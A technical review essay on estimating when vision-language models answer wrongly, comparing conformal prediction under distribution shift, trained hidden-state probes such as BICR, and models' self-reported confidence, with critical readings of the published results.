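In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to 18 VLMs and six multiple-choice datasets. They used the models as released, calibrated on half of each dataset, tested on the other half, and aimed for 90% coverage. They compared three nonconformity scores, including the one described above. The table shows that score's results for InternVL3-8B, which had the highest overall accuracy of the 16 models with usable token probabilities.

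| Dataset | Most options per question | Accuracy | Average set size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 5 | 90.4% | 1.0 | 92.2% |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 6 | 81.8% | 1.3 | 90.4% |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 5 | 58.1% | 2.5 | 92.2% |
| WorldMedQAV (medical images) | 6 | 49.9% | 3.5 | 91.9% |
| MMMU-Pro (harder college questions) | 10 | 30.6% | 6.8 | 89.3% |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 6 | 30.0% | 4.0 | 89.5% |

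Accuracy falls by 60 percentage points from the top of the table to the bottom, but coverage stays within three points of the target because the prediction sets grow. On MMMU-Pro, they contain about seven of the ten options, which satisfies the coverage guarantee but hardly narrows the reviewer's choice.

Coverage was not always this close to the target. Molmo-7B reached only 83.7% on MathVision with a different nonconformity score, which adds up the probabilities of all options at least as likely as the correct one. If half of MathVision's 1,530 questions were used for calibration, chance would typically move coverage by about 1.5 points. A shortfall of more than six points suggests that the two halves were not fully exchangeable or that something went wrong in the procedure. The same nonconformity score gave InternVL3-2B 99.9% coverage on ScienceQA, far above the upper limit for scores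 without ties. Ties are a likely cause, because a very confident model gives several options almost the same cumulative probability.

Azad and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which do not expose token probabilities, to output a likelihood for each option. They also tried this with GPT-4o mini. The published figures are unreliable, since those for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are identical on all six datasets.

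One of their experiments seems to weaken the case for in-domain calibration. They calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, for all 30 ordered pairs. Coverage averaged 92.8%, compared with 93.5% when the calibration and test data came from the same dataset. Only six pairs fell below 90%, the lowest at 83%. But they used the score that tends to produce coverage above the target, so coverage could drop somewhat and still meet it. Calibration on ScienceQA gave 100% coverage on MMMU-Pro, where the models average about 21% accuracy, so the prediction sets probably contained nearly every option. They don't report the set sizes, which would settle this. The coverage figures for MMMU and WorldMedQAV are also identical in all six rows, which may be a copying error.

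### A failure predictor trained for each dataset

A learned estimator can also benefit from in-domain data. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to predict when a vision-language model, CLIP, will misclassify an image. CLIP converts an image and a list of candidate labels into vectors and picks the label whose vector is most similar to the image's, rather than generating text. ViLU combines the image vector, the chosen label's vector, and a weighted mixture of all the candidate labels' vectors, which indicates which alternatives are plausible. A small network then estimates the probability that CLIP's choice is wrong.

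In the main experiments, Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU separately on each of 13 image-classification datasets and tested it on held-out images from the same dataset. Their simplest baseline was CLIP's own top probability, which needs no training. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, ViLU raised AUROC from 80.8% to 89.5%. Averaged over the 13 datasets, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate (FPR95) fell from 70.6% with the baseline to about 30% with ViLU.

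Most of this gain disappeared when the training data came from elsewhere. Lafon and colleagues trained a version of ViLU on CC12M, a large set of captioned web images, and tested it on 12 of the classification datasets. Average FPR95 was 68.6%, barely better than the baseline's 70.5%. They write that ViLU beat the baseline on all 12 datasets, but their figures show that it did so on eight. Training on the combined training images of all 12 datasets, in the same caption format, lowered the average only to 63.1%.

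In a smaller test, ViLU trained on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 73.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same categories, compared with 70.9% for the untrained baseline. Fine-tuning on five labelled drawings per category lowered ViLU's FPR95 to 54.4%. Fine-tuning helped much less on ImageNet-V2, whose images are much closer to the original ImageNet, lowering FPR95 from 54.8% to 52.7%. However, ViLU has no conformal guarantee, and neither AUROC nor FPR95 measures whether its scores are calibrated.

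In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) measured the effect of using calibration data from other datasets on a text-only model. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B to predict which answer the model would reach after writing out its reasoning. If a probe's confidence was high enough, the system returned the predicted answer and skipped the reasoning. With training and calibration data from the same dataset as the test questions, this reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy rose by 0.46 points. With data only from other datasets for the same task, computation fell by 81% and accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

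A threshold that is too lenient in the new domain would produce this pattern of more skipped reasoning and more errors. But the two averages cover different collections of datasets, which could explain part of the difference. The probes also predict what the model will answer, which is easier than predicting whether the answer is correct. Ashok and May report that probes fail to predict correctness on multiple-choice questions.

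| Experiment | Training data for the estimator | Calibration data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azad and colleagues, main results | None | Half of each dataset | Other half |
| Azad and colleagues, transfer | None | One dataset | A different dataset |
| Lafon and colleagues, main results | Training portion of each dataset | None | Test portion of the same dataset |
| Lafon and colleagues, transfer | CC12M | None | 12 other datasets |
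| Ashok and May, main results | Each dataset | Held-out part of the same dataset | Test part of the same dataset |
| Ashok and May, transfer | Other datasets for the same task | Other datasets for the same task | The dataset left out |

### How a change in base accuracy breaks the guarantee

Suppose a probe has calibrated scores on held-out GQA questions, where Qwen3-VL-8B has a base accuracy of 69.0%. Someone then uses it on the ten-option MMMU-Pro, where the model's accuracy is 37.2%. If nothing else changes, the odds correction for label shift multiplies the odds of each score by the ratio of the two base-accuracy odds. These are 0.372/0.628 = 0.592 on MMMU-Pro and 0.690/0.310 = 2.226 on GQA, so the ratio is 0.266. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 on GQA, which become 4 × 0.266 = 1.064 on MMMU-Pro, so an answer with that score is right about 52% of the time.

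| Score, calibrated on GQA | Share correct on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 83% |
| 0.90 | 71% |
| 0.80 | 52% |
| 0.70 | 38% |
| 0.50 | 21% |

A reviewer who wants answers that are at least 80% likely to be right would have to raise the confidence cut-off from 0.80 to about 0.94. AUROC would not change, so a benchmark that reported only AUROC would show perfect transfer.

Prediction sets can lose their coverage in the same way. Suppose the two possible labels are "correct" and "incorrect", and on GQA the set contains the true label for 99% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Coverage is then 0.690 × 0.99 + 0.310 × 0.70 = 90%. If the same rates hold on MMMU-Pro, coverage there is 0.372 × 0.99 + 0.628 × 0.70 = 81%, even with the same procedure and threshold. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) notes that coverage may hardly suffer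 if the classes are almost perfectly separable, but that other cases need a correction.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each label, so that the sets cover 90% of correct answers and 90% of incorrect ones. A change in base accuracy then can't lower overall coverage. But this protects only the sets, and the share of correct answers among those with a score of 0.8 still falls to 52%.

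Even the gap between GQA's training and test portions affects calibration. If a probe's scores were calibrated at the training accuracy of 77.5%, answers scored 0.8 would be correct 72% of the time on the held-out questions. A deployer who wants exchangeable data should therefore sample from the actual work, and split the sample by document if each document has several questions. Otherwise the same documents will appear in both the calibration and test sets, while future questions will concern new documents.

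A real move from GQA to MMMU-Pro changes more than base accuracy, so the 52% figure covers only the easiest part of the problem to correct.

### Guarantees that allow for some shift

Theorists have extended conformal prediction to data that are not exchangeable. Tibshirani and colleagues address covariate shift, in which only the distribution of inputs changes. Their method gives each calibration example a weight w(x) equal to the density of its input x in the target domain divided by that in the calibration domain. The threshold is a weighted quantile, so examples that resemble the target data count for more.

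In the nine-question example above, suppose the six lowest scores belong to photographs and the three highest to charts. Charts make up a third of the calibration set but two-thirds of the target domain, so each chart should count four times as much as a photograph. If the new question is about a chart, the total weight, including the new question's own, is 6 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 4 = 22, and 80% of that is 17.6. The cumulative weight is 14 at a score of 0.62 and 18 at 0.90, so the threshold rises to 0.90 and the prediction set gains a third option. The weights also make the sample less informative. By a common rule of thumb, (Σw)² / Σw², the nine weighted questions provide only as much information as six equally weighted ones.

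Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables and a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test points without a shift and 82.2% after they resampled the test data to create one. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from unlabelled target inputs. They estimated the weights by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from target inputs, then weighting each input by the classifier's odds that it came from the target set.

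Reweighting would be much harder with the 4,096 entries of a Qwen3-VL-8B hidden state than with five variables. A classifier could probably tell charts from GQA photographs almost perfectly, so typical photographs would get weights near zero and the effective sample size would be tiny. The theory also requires that every kind of input in the target domain could occur in the calibration domain, so it wouldn't cover candlestick charts if GQA has none.

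The other assumption, that the relation between input and label stays the same, is also doubtful for hidden states. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) allows that relation to change, but its method uses a sample from the target domain. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that standard covariate shift also treats the target distribution as fixed in advance, and extends the weights to cases where the target distribution depends on earlier data. This could happen if staff saw the calibration results and began sending the model more of the questions it had handled well.

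Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, make no assumption about the kind of shift and instead bound how much coverage it can cost. For independent examples with weights wᵢ between 0 and 1, their result implies

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ)

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of calibration example i and that of the new example. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If every calibration example has weight 1 and a distance of 0.02, a 90% target becomes a guarantee of about 86%. If the images alone reveal which domain they come from, the distance is 1 and the guarantee is empty.

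A tighter version of the bound compares only the distributions of nonconformity scores, but it can still be very loose. In the two-label example, the fall in base accuracy from 69.0% to 37.2% can produce a distance of up to 0.318 between the score distributions. At that distance, the tighter version guarantees only about 37% coverage, although the sets in the example had 81%.

The user must also fix the weights in advance, without looking at the data. This is reasonable when drift is gradual, because recent examples are then likely to be the most relevant. On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% coverage target for a long stretch, while a weighted version stayed near it. A bank whose chart designs change slowly could use the same approach to keep its calibration current. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*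 (2023) extends the weighted method from coverage to other measures of error.

| Method | What may change | What the user must know about the target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Nothing | Graded answers from the domain |
| Correction for base accuracy | Share of correct answers | That share, or a good estimate of it |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Inputs | The density ratio, or many unlabelled inputs that overlap with the calibration data |
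| Bound without exchangeability | Anything | That the shift is small, and which calibration examples are closest |

None of these methods gives a useful guarantee when the user knows nothing about the domain. This supports in-domain calibration, since a sample of graded answers is often easier to get than a reliable density ratio.

### When the target domain has no labels

The main objection is that deployers often have no such sample. Grading answers about medical scans takes a specialist's time, and the outcome of a financial forecast may not be known for months. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that saves money by not measuring its patients' outcomes and asks another hospital for prediction intervals instead. Their solution works if the two hospitals' patients differ only in the proportions of known groups. A hospital that starts using a VLM on a new type of scan has no comparable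 partner to ask.

The developer of a general-purpose assistant can't list its domains in advance. A user may upload a candlestick chart, a photograph of a rash and a scanned contract. The developer can calibrate on last month's uploads, but the guarantee would only hold on average across them and could hide a high error rate on rare domains. If the product shows a confidence score with every answer, it will show one for the contract even if no one has ever graded an answer about contracts. An estimator's behavior without target labels therefore matters even to a developer who accepts the whole statistical argument.

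## The case for trained probes that transfer

A deployer with no graded answers from a new domain can still use an estimator trained in another domain, if it transfers. One proposal is to train a probe in a domain where answers are easy to grade, such as everyday photographs, and apply it everywhere. This assumes that a VLM's hidden states contain information about whether its answer is right, and that part of this information takes the same form for photographs, scans and charts. A probe should transfer if it learns the shared part, but not if it learns a pattern specific to GQA, for example that the model is usually right about colours.

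In plots by Stacey and colleagues, better and worse trivia answers largely stopped separating once the training data came from a different task, which counts against this view. Its supporters can reply that ordinary training does not favour features that transfer. Two features may predict correctness equally well on GQA even if only one of them works on charts, so the training needs something besides GQA labels to favour the one that works on both.

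### What each probe reads, and when

P(I Know) uses the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, to estimate whether the answer will be right.

SAPLMA reads the same layer at the last token of the answer. Its inventors designed it for statements that are true or false by themselves, such as "Paris is the capital of France." An answer such as "red" can't be judged true or false without the question, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues run the VLM on the image, question and answer together before reading the hidden state.

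InternalInspector also reads the end of the answer, but it takes three vectors from every layer: the output of attention, which moves information between positions; the output of the feed-forward network, which processes each position separately; and the resulting hidden state. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this makes 36 layers × 4,096 dimensions × 3 vectors, or about 442,000 numbers. InternalInspector treats them as an image with three colour channels and compresses them with a network originally built for image recognition. Part of its training loss pulls the compressed versions of correct answers together and pushes them away from those of incorrect ones.

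For each token in the answer, CCPS pushes the final-layer state in five equal steps, in a direction meant to make the token less likely, and records 75 numbers. These include how large a push it takes to change the model's most likely token and how much the output probabilities change.

| Probe | Hidden states | Timing | Trainable parameters for Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(I Know) | Final layer, end of prompt | Before the answer | 3.0 million on average |
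| BICR | Final layer, end of prompt | Before the answer | 0.6 million on average |
| SAPLMA | Final layer, end of answer | After the answer | 1.1 million |
| InternalInspector | All layers, end of answer | After the answer | 11.3 million |
| CCPS | Final layer, every answer token | After the answer | 22,000 |

A probe that uses only the prompt lets a system send a question to a person before the model starts to answer. However, it can't detect mistakes the model makes while writing. This hardly matters for the one-word answers of Qwen3-VL-8B, but it could matter for the longer answers of InternVL3.5-14B.

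### How BICR uses a black image

P(I Know), SAPLMA, InternalInspector and CCPS learn only from ordinary images and correctness labels. BICR adds a comparison intended to steer the probe towards features that depend on the image. A VLM asked the colour of a banana can answer "yellow" from its knowledge of language, whatever the photograph shows. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call this visual ungroundedness and cite earlier work in which some attention heads attended up to five times more strongly to text than to the image. A probe trained only on hidden states from normal use has no examples of hidden states produced without the image.

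Training proceeds as follows:

1. Run the VLM on the real image and the question, and store the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt.
2. Replace the image with a solid black one of the same size, keep the question, and store the hidden state at the same position.
3. Pass both states through the same small network, which gives a score p for the real image and a score b for the black one.
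4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss.

The loss has three terms:

L = L_bce + β L_brier + λ L_rank

L_bce = −(1/n) Σᵢ [w yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

L_rank = Σᵢ yᵢ max(0, γ − (pᵢ − bᵢ)) / Σᵢ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if the model's answer to question i is correct and 0 otherwise. The first term is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier, and the weight w gives correct and incorrect answers equal total influence. The second term is the Brier score, computed with the real images. The ranking loss penalizes a correct answer unless its score with the real image exceeds its score with the black image by at least the margin γ. An automated search chooses β, λ, γ and the size of the network.

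Suppose Qwen3-VL-8B correctly names the colour of an apple, and the probe gives a score of 0.80 with the photograph and 0.76 with the black image. The search chose an average margin of 0.09 for this model. The gap between the scores is 0.04, so the ranking loss for this sample is 0.05. With the model's average weights, λ = 0.20 and β = 0.26, the ranking term, which is the only one that uses the black image, adds 0.010 to the loss. The Brier term adds 0.010 and the cross-entropy 0.065. Training can remove the ranking loss by raising the first score to 0.85, lowering the second to 0.71, or doing some of both. Widening the gap beyond 0.09 doesn't reduce the ranking loss any further.

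If the model had named the wrong colour, the ranking term would be zero, and the cross-entropy of 1.61 would push the score of 0.80 down sharply. If the ranking loss were applied to this sample, it would push the score up, against the other two terms. Reversing its direction for wrong answers would not obviously help either, since a model can be wrong because it did not use the image or because it misread it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore apply the ranking loss only to correct answers and leave a version that also constrains incorrect ones to later work.

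If replacing the image did not change the hidden state, the two scores would be equal whatever the network's weights. The sample would incur the full penalty γ, but no adjustment to the weights could reduce it, so the probe would learn nothing from the ranking loss in the most extreme cases of ungroundedness. The probe has to learn from correct answers whose hidden states do change, which can train it to give lower scores to states that resemble those from black images.

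At inference, the VLM runs once, on the real image, and the trained probe scores the resulting state. BICR therefore takes no more compute to run than P(I Know). It also never computes the gap for the question it is scoring.

### What the ranking loss contributes

Khanmohammadi and colleagues removed parts of the loss one at a time and retrained the probe. Without the ranking loss, AUROC on the VLCB test questions fell by 3.32 points, from 78.63% to 75.31%, averaged over the five VLMs. ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.081 and the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.196. Removing only the Brier term lowered AUROC less, by 0.61 points, but raised ECE more, to 0.085. In a test that treats each VLM as a single observation, the effects of the ranking loss on AUROC and the Brier score remained significant, but its effect on ECE did not.

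P(I Know), whose only loss is cross-entropy, offers a check on these figures, because the authors tuned it separately with the same search.

| AUROC (%) | BICR | Without ranking loss | Cross-entropy only | P(I Know) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.1 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 78.9 | 72.9 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 76.4 | 74.1 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 81.1 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 78.5 |
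| Gemma-3-27B | 76.6 | 75.3 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 76.6 |

The last two columns should be nearly equal, and they are for three models. On LLaVA-NeXT-13B, however, the stripped-down BICR does five points worse than P(I Know). The ablation's largest gain, six points on that model, is therefore due more to a weak baseline than to the ranking loss. BICR beats P(I Know) by 1.6 points on that model and 2.1 on average, which is probably the better estimate of what its extra loss terms add.

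The ranking loss works mainly by lowering the scores of wrong answers. It reduces their average from 0.49 to 0.42, while the average for correct answers falls only from 0.72 to 0.70. It does not improve calibration in every case, and on Qwen3-VL-8B it raises ECE from 0.049 to 0.089.

The choice of a black image seems to matter a great deal. On Qwen3-VL-8B, training BICR with white images, random noise, blurred originals or originals with shuffled pixels instead lowered AUROC to between 68% and 72%, well below the 77% that the probe reaches with no ranking loss. The paper concludes that the replacement should contain as little information as possible, but this doesn't explain why white images do worse, since they contain no more information than black ones.

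The published figures for these four runs also look faulty. For the white image, the accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) are consistent only if incorrect answers are the positive class, but elsewhere in the paper correct answers are. Someone should repeat the comparison before drawing conclusions from it.

### Answers that stay the same when the image changes

If BICR detects answers that don't depend on the image, its advantage should be largest on those answers. To find them, Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced each VLCB image with a random natural image and checked whether the first token of the answer changed. Depending on the model, it stayed the same for 30% (Gemma-3-27B) to 63% (DeepSeek-VL2) of the questions. No estimator was trained on these swapped images.

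On these unchanged answers, BICR was compared with seven other estimators on each of five VLMs, and its Brier score was significantly lower in 31 of the 35 comparisons. The four exceptions were all on Gemma-3-27B. Averaged over the five VLMs, BICR's Brier score is about 0.010 lower than that of P(I Know) both on the unchanged answers and on the whole test set. This does not support the authors' claim that BICR's calibration advantage is concentrated on the unchanged answers. The two figures average the five training runs in slightly different ways, but a strong concentration should still be visible.

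Most of the unchanged answers are correct. Qwen3-VL-8B gets 73.5% of them right, compared with 65.9% of the rest, so a good estimator should not give them low scores as a group. A separate analysis therefore covers only unchanged answers that were wrong even though the model gave their first token a probability above 0.8. BICR's average score for these was 0.52 across the five VLMs, compared with 0.65 for P(I Know). The lower score is useful because these are the errors a reviewer would most like to catch. But the subset contains only wrong answers, so any estimator that gives lower scores will do better on it, whatever the reason.

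In their financial study, Khanmohammadi and colleagues repeated the test, replacing each chart with a random image. The table gives results for the unchanged answers, pooled over the five VLMs. The last column is the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the accuracy on those answers.

| Condition | Unchanged answers | Share correct | BICR's mean score | BICR's Brier score | Best other estimator | Constant |
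|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMME | 14,736 | 42% | 0.49 | 0.235 | 0.302 (InternalInspector) | 0.244 |
| MME-Finance, English | 2,298 | 45% | 0.53 | 0.265 | 0.282 (InternalInspector) | 0.248 |
| MME-Finance, Chinese | 2,215 | 27% | 0.48 | 0.259 | 0.263 (P(True)) | 0.197 |
| FinChart-Bench | 8,542 | 61% | 0.65 | 0.257 | 0.244 (InternalInspector) | 0.238 |

BICR has the lowest Brier score of the seven estimators in the first three conditions, although its lead over P(True) on the Chinese questions is within sampling error. It beats the constant only on FinMME. On the Chinese questions, its average confidence is about 21 points above the accuracy, so it is badly overconfident there, though less so than most of the others.

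The paper concludes that only BICR lowers its confidence when a model doesn't use the figure. Its table doesn't establish this, because it has no scores for answers that did change or for P(I Know).

BICR showed no advantage on FinChart-Bench. InternalInspector and SAPLMA had slightly lower Brier scores, but the differences were within sampling error. Khanmohammadi and colleagues suggest that models can answer many of these questions from the text alone, in which case an answer that stays the same without the chart doesn't indicate a problem. They treat the result as a limit of the test rather than a failure of BICR. They may be right, but they don't check this, for instance by separating out the questions a model can answer without a chart.

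Another weakness of the test, in both studies, is that the first token can stay the same even when the model used the image. If POPE asks whether a photograph contains a spoon and the right answer is "no", a random replacement probably has no spoon either, and a model that examines both images carefully will say "no" twice. The true/false questions in FinChart-Bench have the same problem. A model that answers in full sentences may also begin with "The" whatever the image shows. The unchanged answers therefore include sound answers as well as ungrounded ones.

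### Why the gap is only a proxy

The black image used in training has a similar limitation. Khanmohammadi and colleagues treat a prediction as more grounded the more the hidden state differs between the real image and the black one. They describe this difference as necessary but not sufficient for real use of the image. For example, the difference could be large because the hidden state encodes that a photograph shows a kitchen, even if the model says the banana is yellow based on language alone.

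A solid black image is also an unusual input, so the state it produces may partly encode that the picture is black, and not only that visual information is missing. A probe that learns to recognize such states may have learned little about cases where the model fails to use a clear photograph.

Even a perfect measure of image use would miss many errors. The model in the opening candlestick example used the chart but misread it. Replacing the chart with a black image would presumably have changed the model's hidden state a great deal. The ranking loss does not directly help a probe detect such misreadings. The paper suggests that interventions on individual visual tokens would measure grounding more directly, since they could show whether a particular part of the image changes the answer.

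### Transfer between text datasets

Researchers working on text-only models have tried other ways to keep probes from relying on dataset-specific features, such as restricting the probe's input. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to BICR, discards the hidden state and keeps only a measure of how it changes from layer to layer. For each layer, it compares the direction of the change with the parts of the text to which the layer attends. A close match suggests that the layer is mostly moving information around within the text, while a poor match suggests that it is adding knowledge stored in the model's weights. The probe receives only one number per layer, which leaves little room for information about the question's topic.

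The study tested ICR Probe on three language models and four question-answering datasets, including SQuAD and TriviaQA. When training and test data came from the same dataset, ICR Probe had a higher AUROC than SAPLMA in ten of twelve cases. When they came from different datasets, average AUROC fell by 8.6% for ICR Probe, 10.2% for SAPLMA and 11.7% for a probe that predicts how much a model's repeated answers would differ in meaning. ICR Probe's smaller drop fits the idea that narrower features transfer better, but the advantage over SAPLMA is only 1.6 points, and the study gives no margin of error. The datasets are also far more similar to each other than photographs are to financial charts, and the study reports nothing about calibration.

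Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, used similar features to test transfer between languages. They measured how hidden states and attention change between layers, added statistics on token probabilities, and trained a small network to detect false answers from six language models. They used 772 TruthfulQA questions, in English and in Arabic translation, and HalluScore, a separate Arabic dataset. Within a single dataset, average AUROC ranged from 57.0% for Phi-4-mini on HalluScore to 82.9% for Aya on English TruthfulQA.

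Moving the detector between English and Arabic lowered performance for all six models, even though the questions were the same. Broadly multilingual models such as Aya and Phi-4-mini lost less than those built mainly for Arabic. Alansari and colleagues rescaled the features of each language separately because token probabilities are systematically lower in Arabic. This made the test easier than VLCB's in one respect, since rescaling requires a batch of unlabelled answers in the new language. The test sets have only about 200 questions each, so differences of a few points between models could be due to chance.

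In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning and found that the distance between domains also matters. They cut each chain into pieces that end in an intermediate answer and trained a probe on the final-layer hidden state at the end of each piece. The datasets were GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (harder problems), AIME (a difficult competition) and KnowLogic (logic puzzles). The table shows AUROC and ECE for the 8-billion-parameter model R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

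| Training data | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 82%, 0.05 | 84%, 0.03 | 80%, 0.10 | 67%, 0.07 |
| GSM8K | – | 80%, 0.08 | 69%, 0.25 | 56%, 0.10 |
| MATH | 83%, 0.04 | – | 76%, 0.28 | 63%, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 77%, 0.17 | 74%, 0.19 | 81%, 0.31 | – |

Probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH. The paper reports that transfer from logic to mathematics is unreliable, but the problem is mostly poor calibration. A probe trained on logic puzzles ranks AIME answers as well as one trained on AIME, although its ECE is three times as high. A change in base accuracy would produce this pattern, and may also explain why probes trained on the easier mathematics datasets are poorly calibrated on AIME. When probes trained on GSM8K are tested on logic puzzles, AUROC drops to 56%, so they rank answers only slightly better than chance.

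The same study found a much weaker signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model not trained in long reasoning. VLCB's short answers leave no room for long reasoning, so the benchmark may understate how well probes could work on models that reason before answering. On MATH, the probe could also predict correctness well before the model stated an intermediate answer, which supports reading hidden states early, as P(I Know) and BICR do.

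The most recent of these studies, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026), looks for features that control the model's output, on the theory that they will survive a shift better than features that only correlate with correct answers. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged with "Yes" or "No" whether each program was correct. To find the relevant part of the hidden state, the researchers copied a small set of directions from one example into another, adjusting the directions until copying them made the second example's verdict match the first's. They then trained a linear probe on those directions alone.

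This probe predicted the correctness of Qwen3-Coder's verdicts better than any other method when the programming language changed between training and test, among Python, C++ and Java. Its AUROC was 9 points above that of the model's own confidence, compared with 11 points without a shift. It was also 4 points above that of the best method that does not use such interventions. The advantage did not hold consistently for gpt-oss-20b, or when the benchmark changed between algorithmic puzzles and practical tasks that call software libraries. No predictor of verdict correctness transferred reliably between benchmarks.

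Predicting whether the program itself was correct worked better across benchmarks, but Campos and colleagues found that the predictors succeeded largely by recognizing problems on which the model tends to fail. The predictors had limited ability to tell working programs from broken ones for the same problem, so relying on AUROC alone can be misleading.

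## The case for using the model's own report of confidence

A self-report method has no training set, so it can't learn patterns that hold on GQA and fail on charts. The VLM's own training data also probably included far more charts and scans than a probe's 20,000 training questions about photographs, so its confidence reports may be more accurate for answers about such images. Self-reports can also work on models available only through an online interface, where probes can't run.

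The lack of training also has a drawback. A probe learns from graded answers, which ties its scores to the model's accuracy, at least on the training data. Self-reports have no similar step to ensure that a model is right nine times in ten when it states 90% confidence. They could therefore rank answers well and still be badly calibrated, and most of the evidence is consistent with this.

### How the three methods work

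Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) for text-only models in 2022. Khanmohammadi and colleagues adapt it to images in four steps:

1. The VLM answers the question as usual.
2. It then receives the image, the question and its own answer, with a new question: is the proposed answer correct? Option A is "no", option B is "yes", and the reply must be a letter.
3. A program reads the logit of each letter, which is the raw score the model computes before choosing a token. Variants such as "b" and "(B)" count as the same letter, and the highest logit among them represents it.
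4. The two logits, ℓ_A and ℓ_B, give the confidence score:

P(True) = exp(ℓ_B) / (exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_B))

If the logit for "yes" is 1.5 higher than the logit for "no", the score is 0.82. The method needs one extra model call, which produces a single token.

Self-Probing also needs one extra call. The model receives the question, its own answer described as a "possible answer", and a request to state how likely that answer is to be correct, from 0 to 100%. A program finds the number in the reply and divides it by 100.

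Prompt Ensembles requires much more computation. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini first rewrites the question in ten ways that keep its meaning and leave any answer options unchanged. The VLM then answers the original and all ten rewordings, so the method adds one call to gpt-5-mini and ten to the VLM. Each of the eleven answers gets a score equal to the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.60. The final confidence is the average of the eleven scores.

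The idea is that an answer the model is sure of should stay the same when the question is reworded, but the average probability doesn't depend on whether the eleven answers agree. If the model answers "3" to six wordings and "5" to the other five, each with a probability of 0.9, the confidence score is still 0.9.

Only Self-Probing works with nothing but the model's text. P(True) and Prompt Ensembles need token probabilities, which some online interfaces provide and others don't.

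### Ranking on financial questions

The strongest evidence for self-reports comes from the financial study. The table shows each estimator's AUROC, in percent, over the combined answers of all five VLMs.

| | FinMME | FinChart-Bench | MME-Finance, English | MME-Finance, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 65.8 | 65.0 | **73.7** | **77.4** |
| Self-Probing | 61.2 | 57.6 | 62.3 | 60.4 |
| Prompt Ensembles | 62.1 | **69.5** | 66.7 | 66.3 |
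| SAPLMA | 63.5 | 64.4 | 60.2 | 59.3 |
| CCPS | 56.4 | 57.8 | 53.7 | 47.3 |
| InternalInspector | 61.6 | 62.1 | 58.9 | 50.6 |
| BICR | **68.5** | 59.0 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

A self-report method ranks answers best in three of the four conditions. On the English MME-Finance questions, P(True) leads BICR by 11.8 points, far more than chance would explain. On the Chinese questions, all four trained estimators perform about as well as guessing, with CCPS slightly worse.

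Khanmohammadi and colleagues also computed AUROC separately for each of the 20 combinations of model and condition. P(True) came first in eight, BICR in five, SAPLMA, Self-Probing and Prompt Ensembles in two each, and InternalInspector in one. Self-report methods came first in 12 of the 20. The estimators' ranks differed more consistently across the combinations than chance would explain (Friedman test, p < 10⁻⁶). However, someone who used P(True) throughout would still have missed the highest AUROC in 12 combinations.

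The way the model reports its confidence matters a great deal. P(True) beats Self-Probing by 5 to 17 points in every condition, although both methods query the same model about the same answer. P(True) uses the probability of a "yes", which can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas Self-Probing uses stated percentages, which tend to be a few round numbers and therefore give many answers the same score.

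### One benchmark in two languages

The study treats the English and Chinese versions of MME-Finance as a natural experiment on the effect of language, although their questions don't match exactly. From English to Chinese, the AUROC of P(True) falls in four of the five models, including some whose base accuracy hardly changes. Its pooled AUROC rises from 73.7% to 77.4%, which can make P(True) look robust to the change in language.

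| Base accuracy (%) | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.9 | 56.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.9 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 28.3 | 6.9 |

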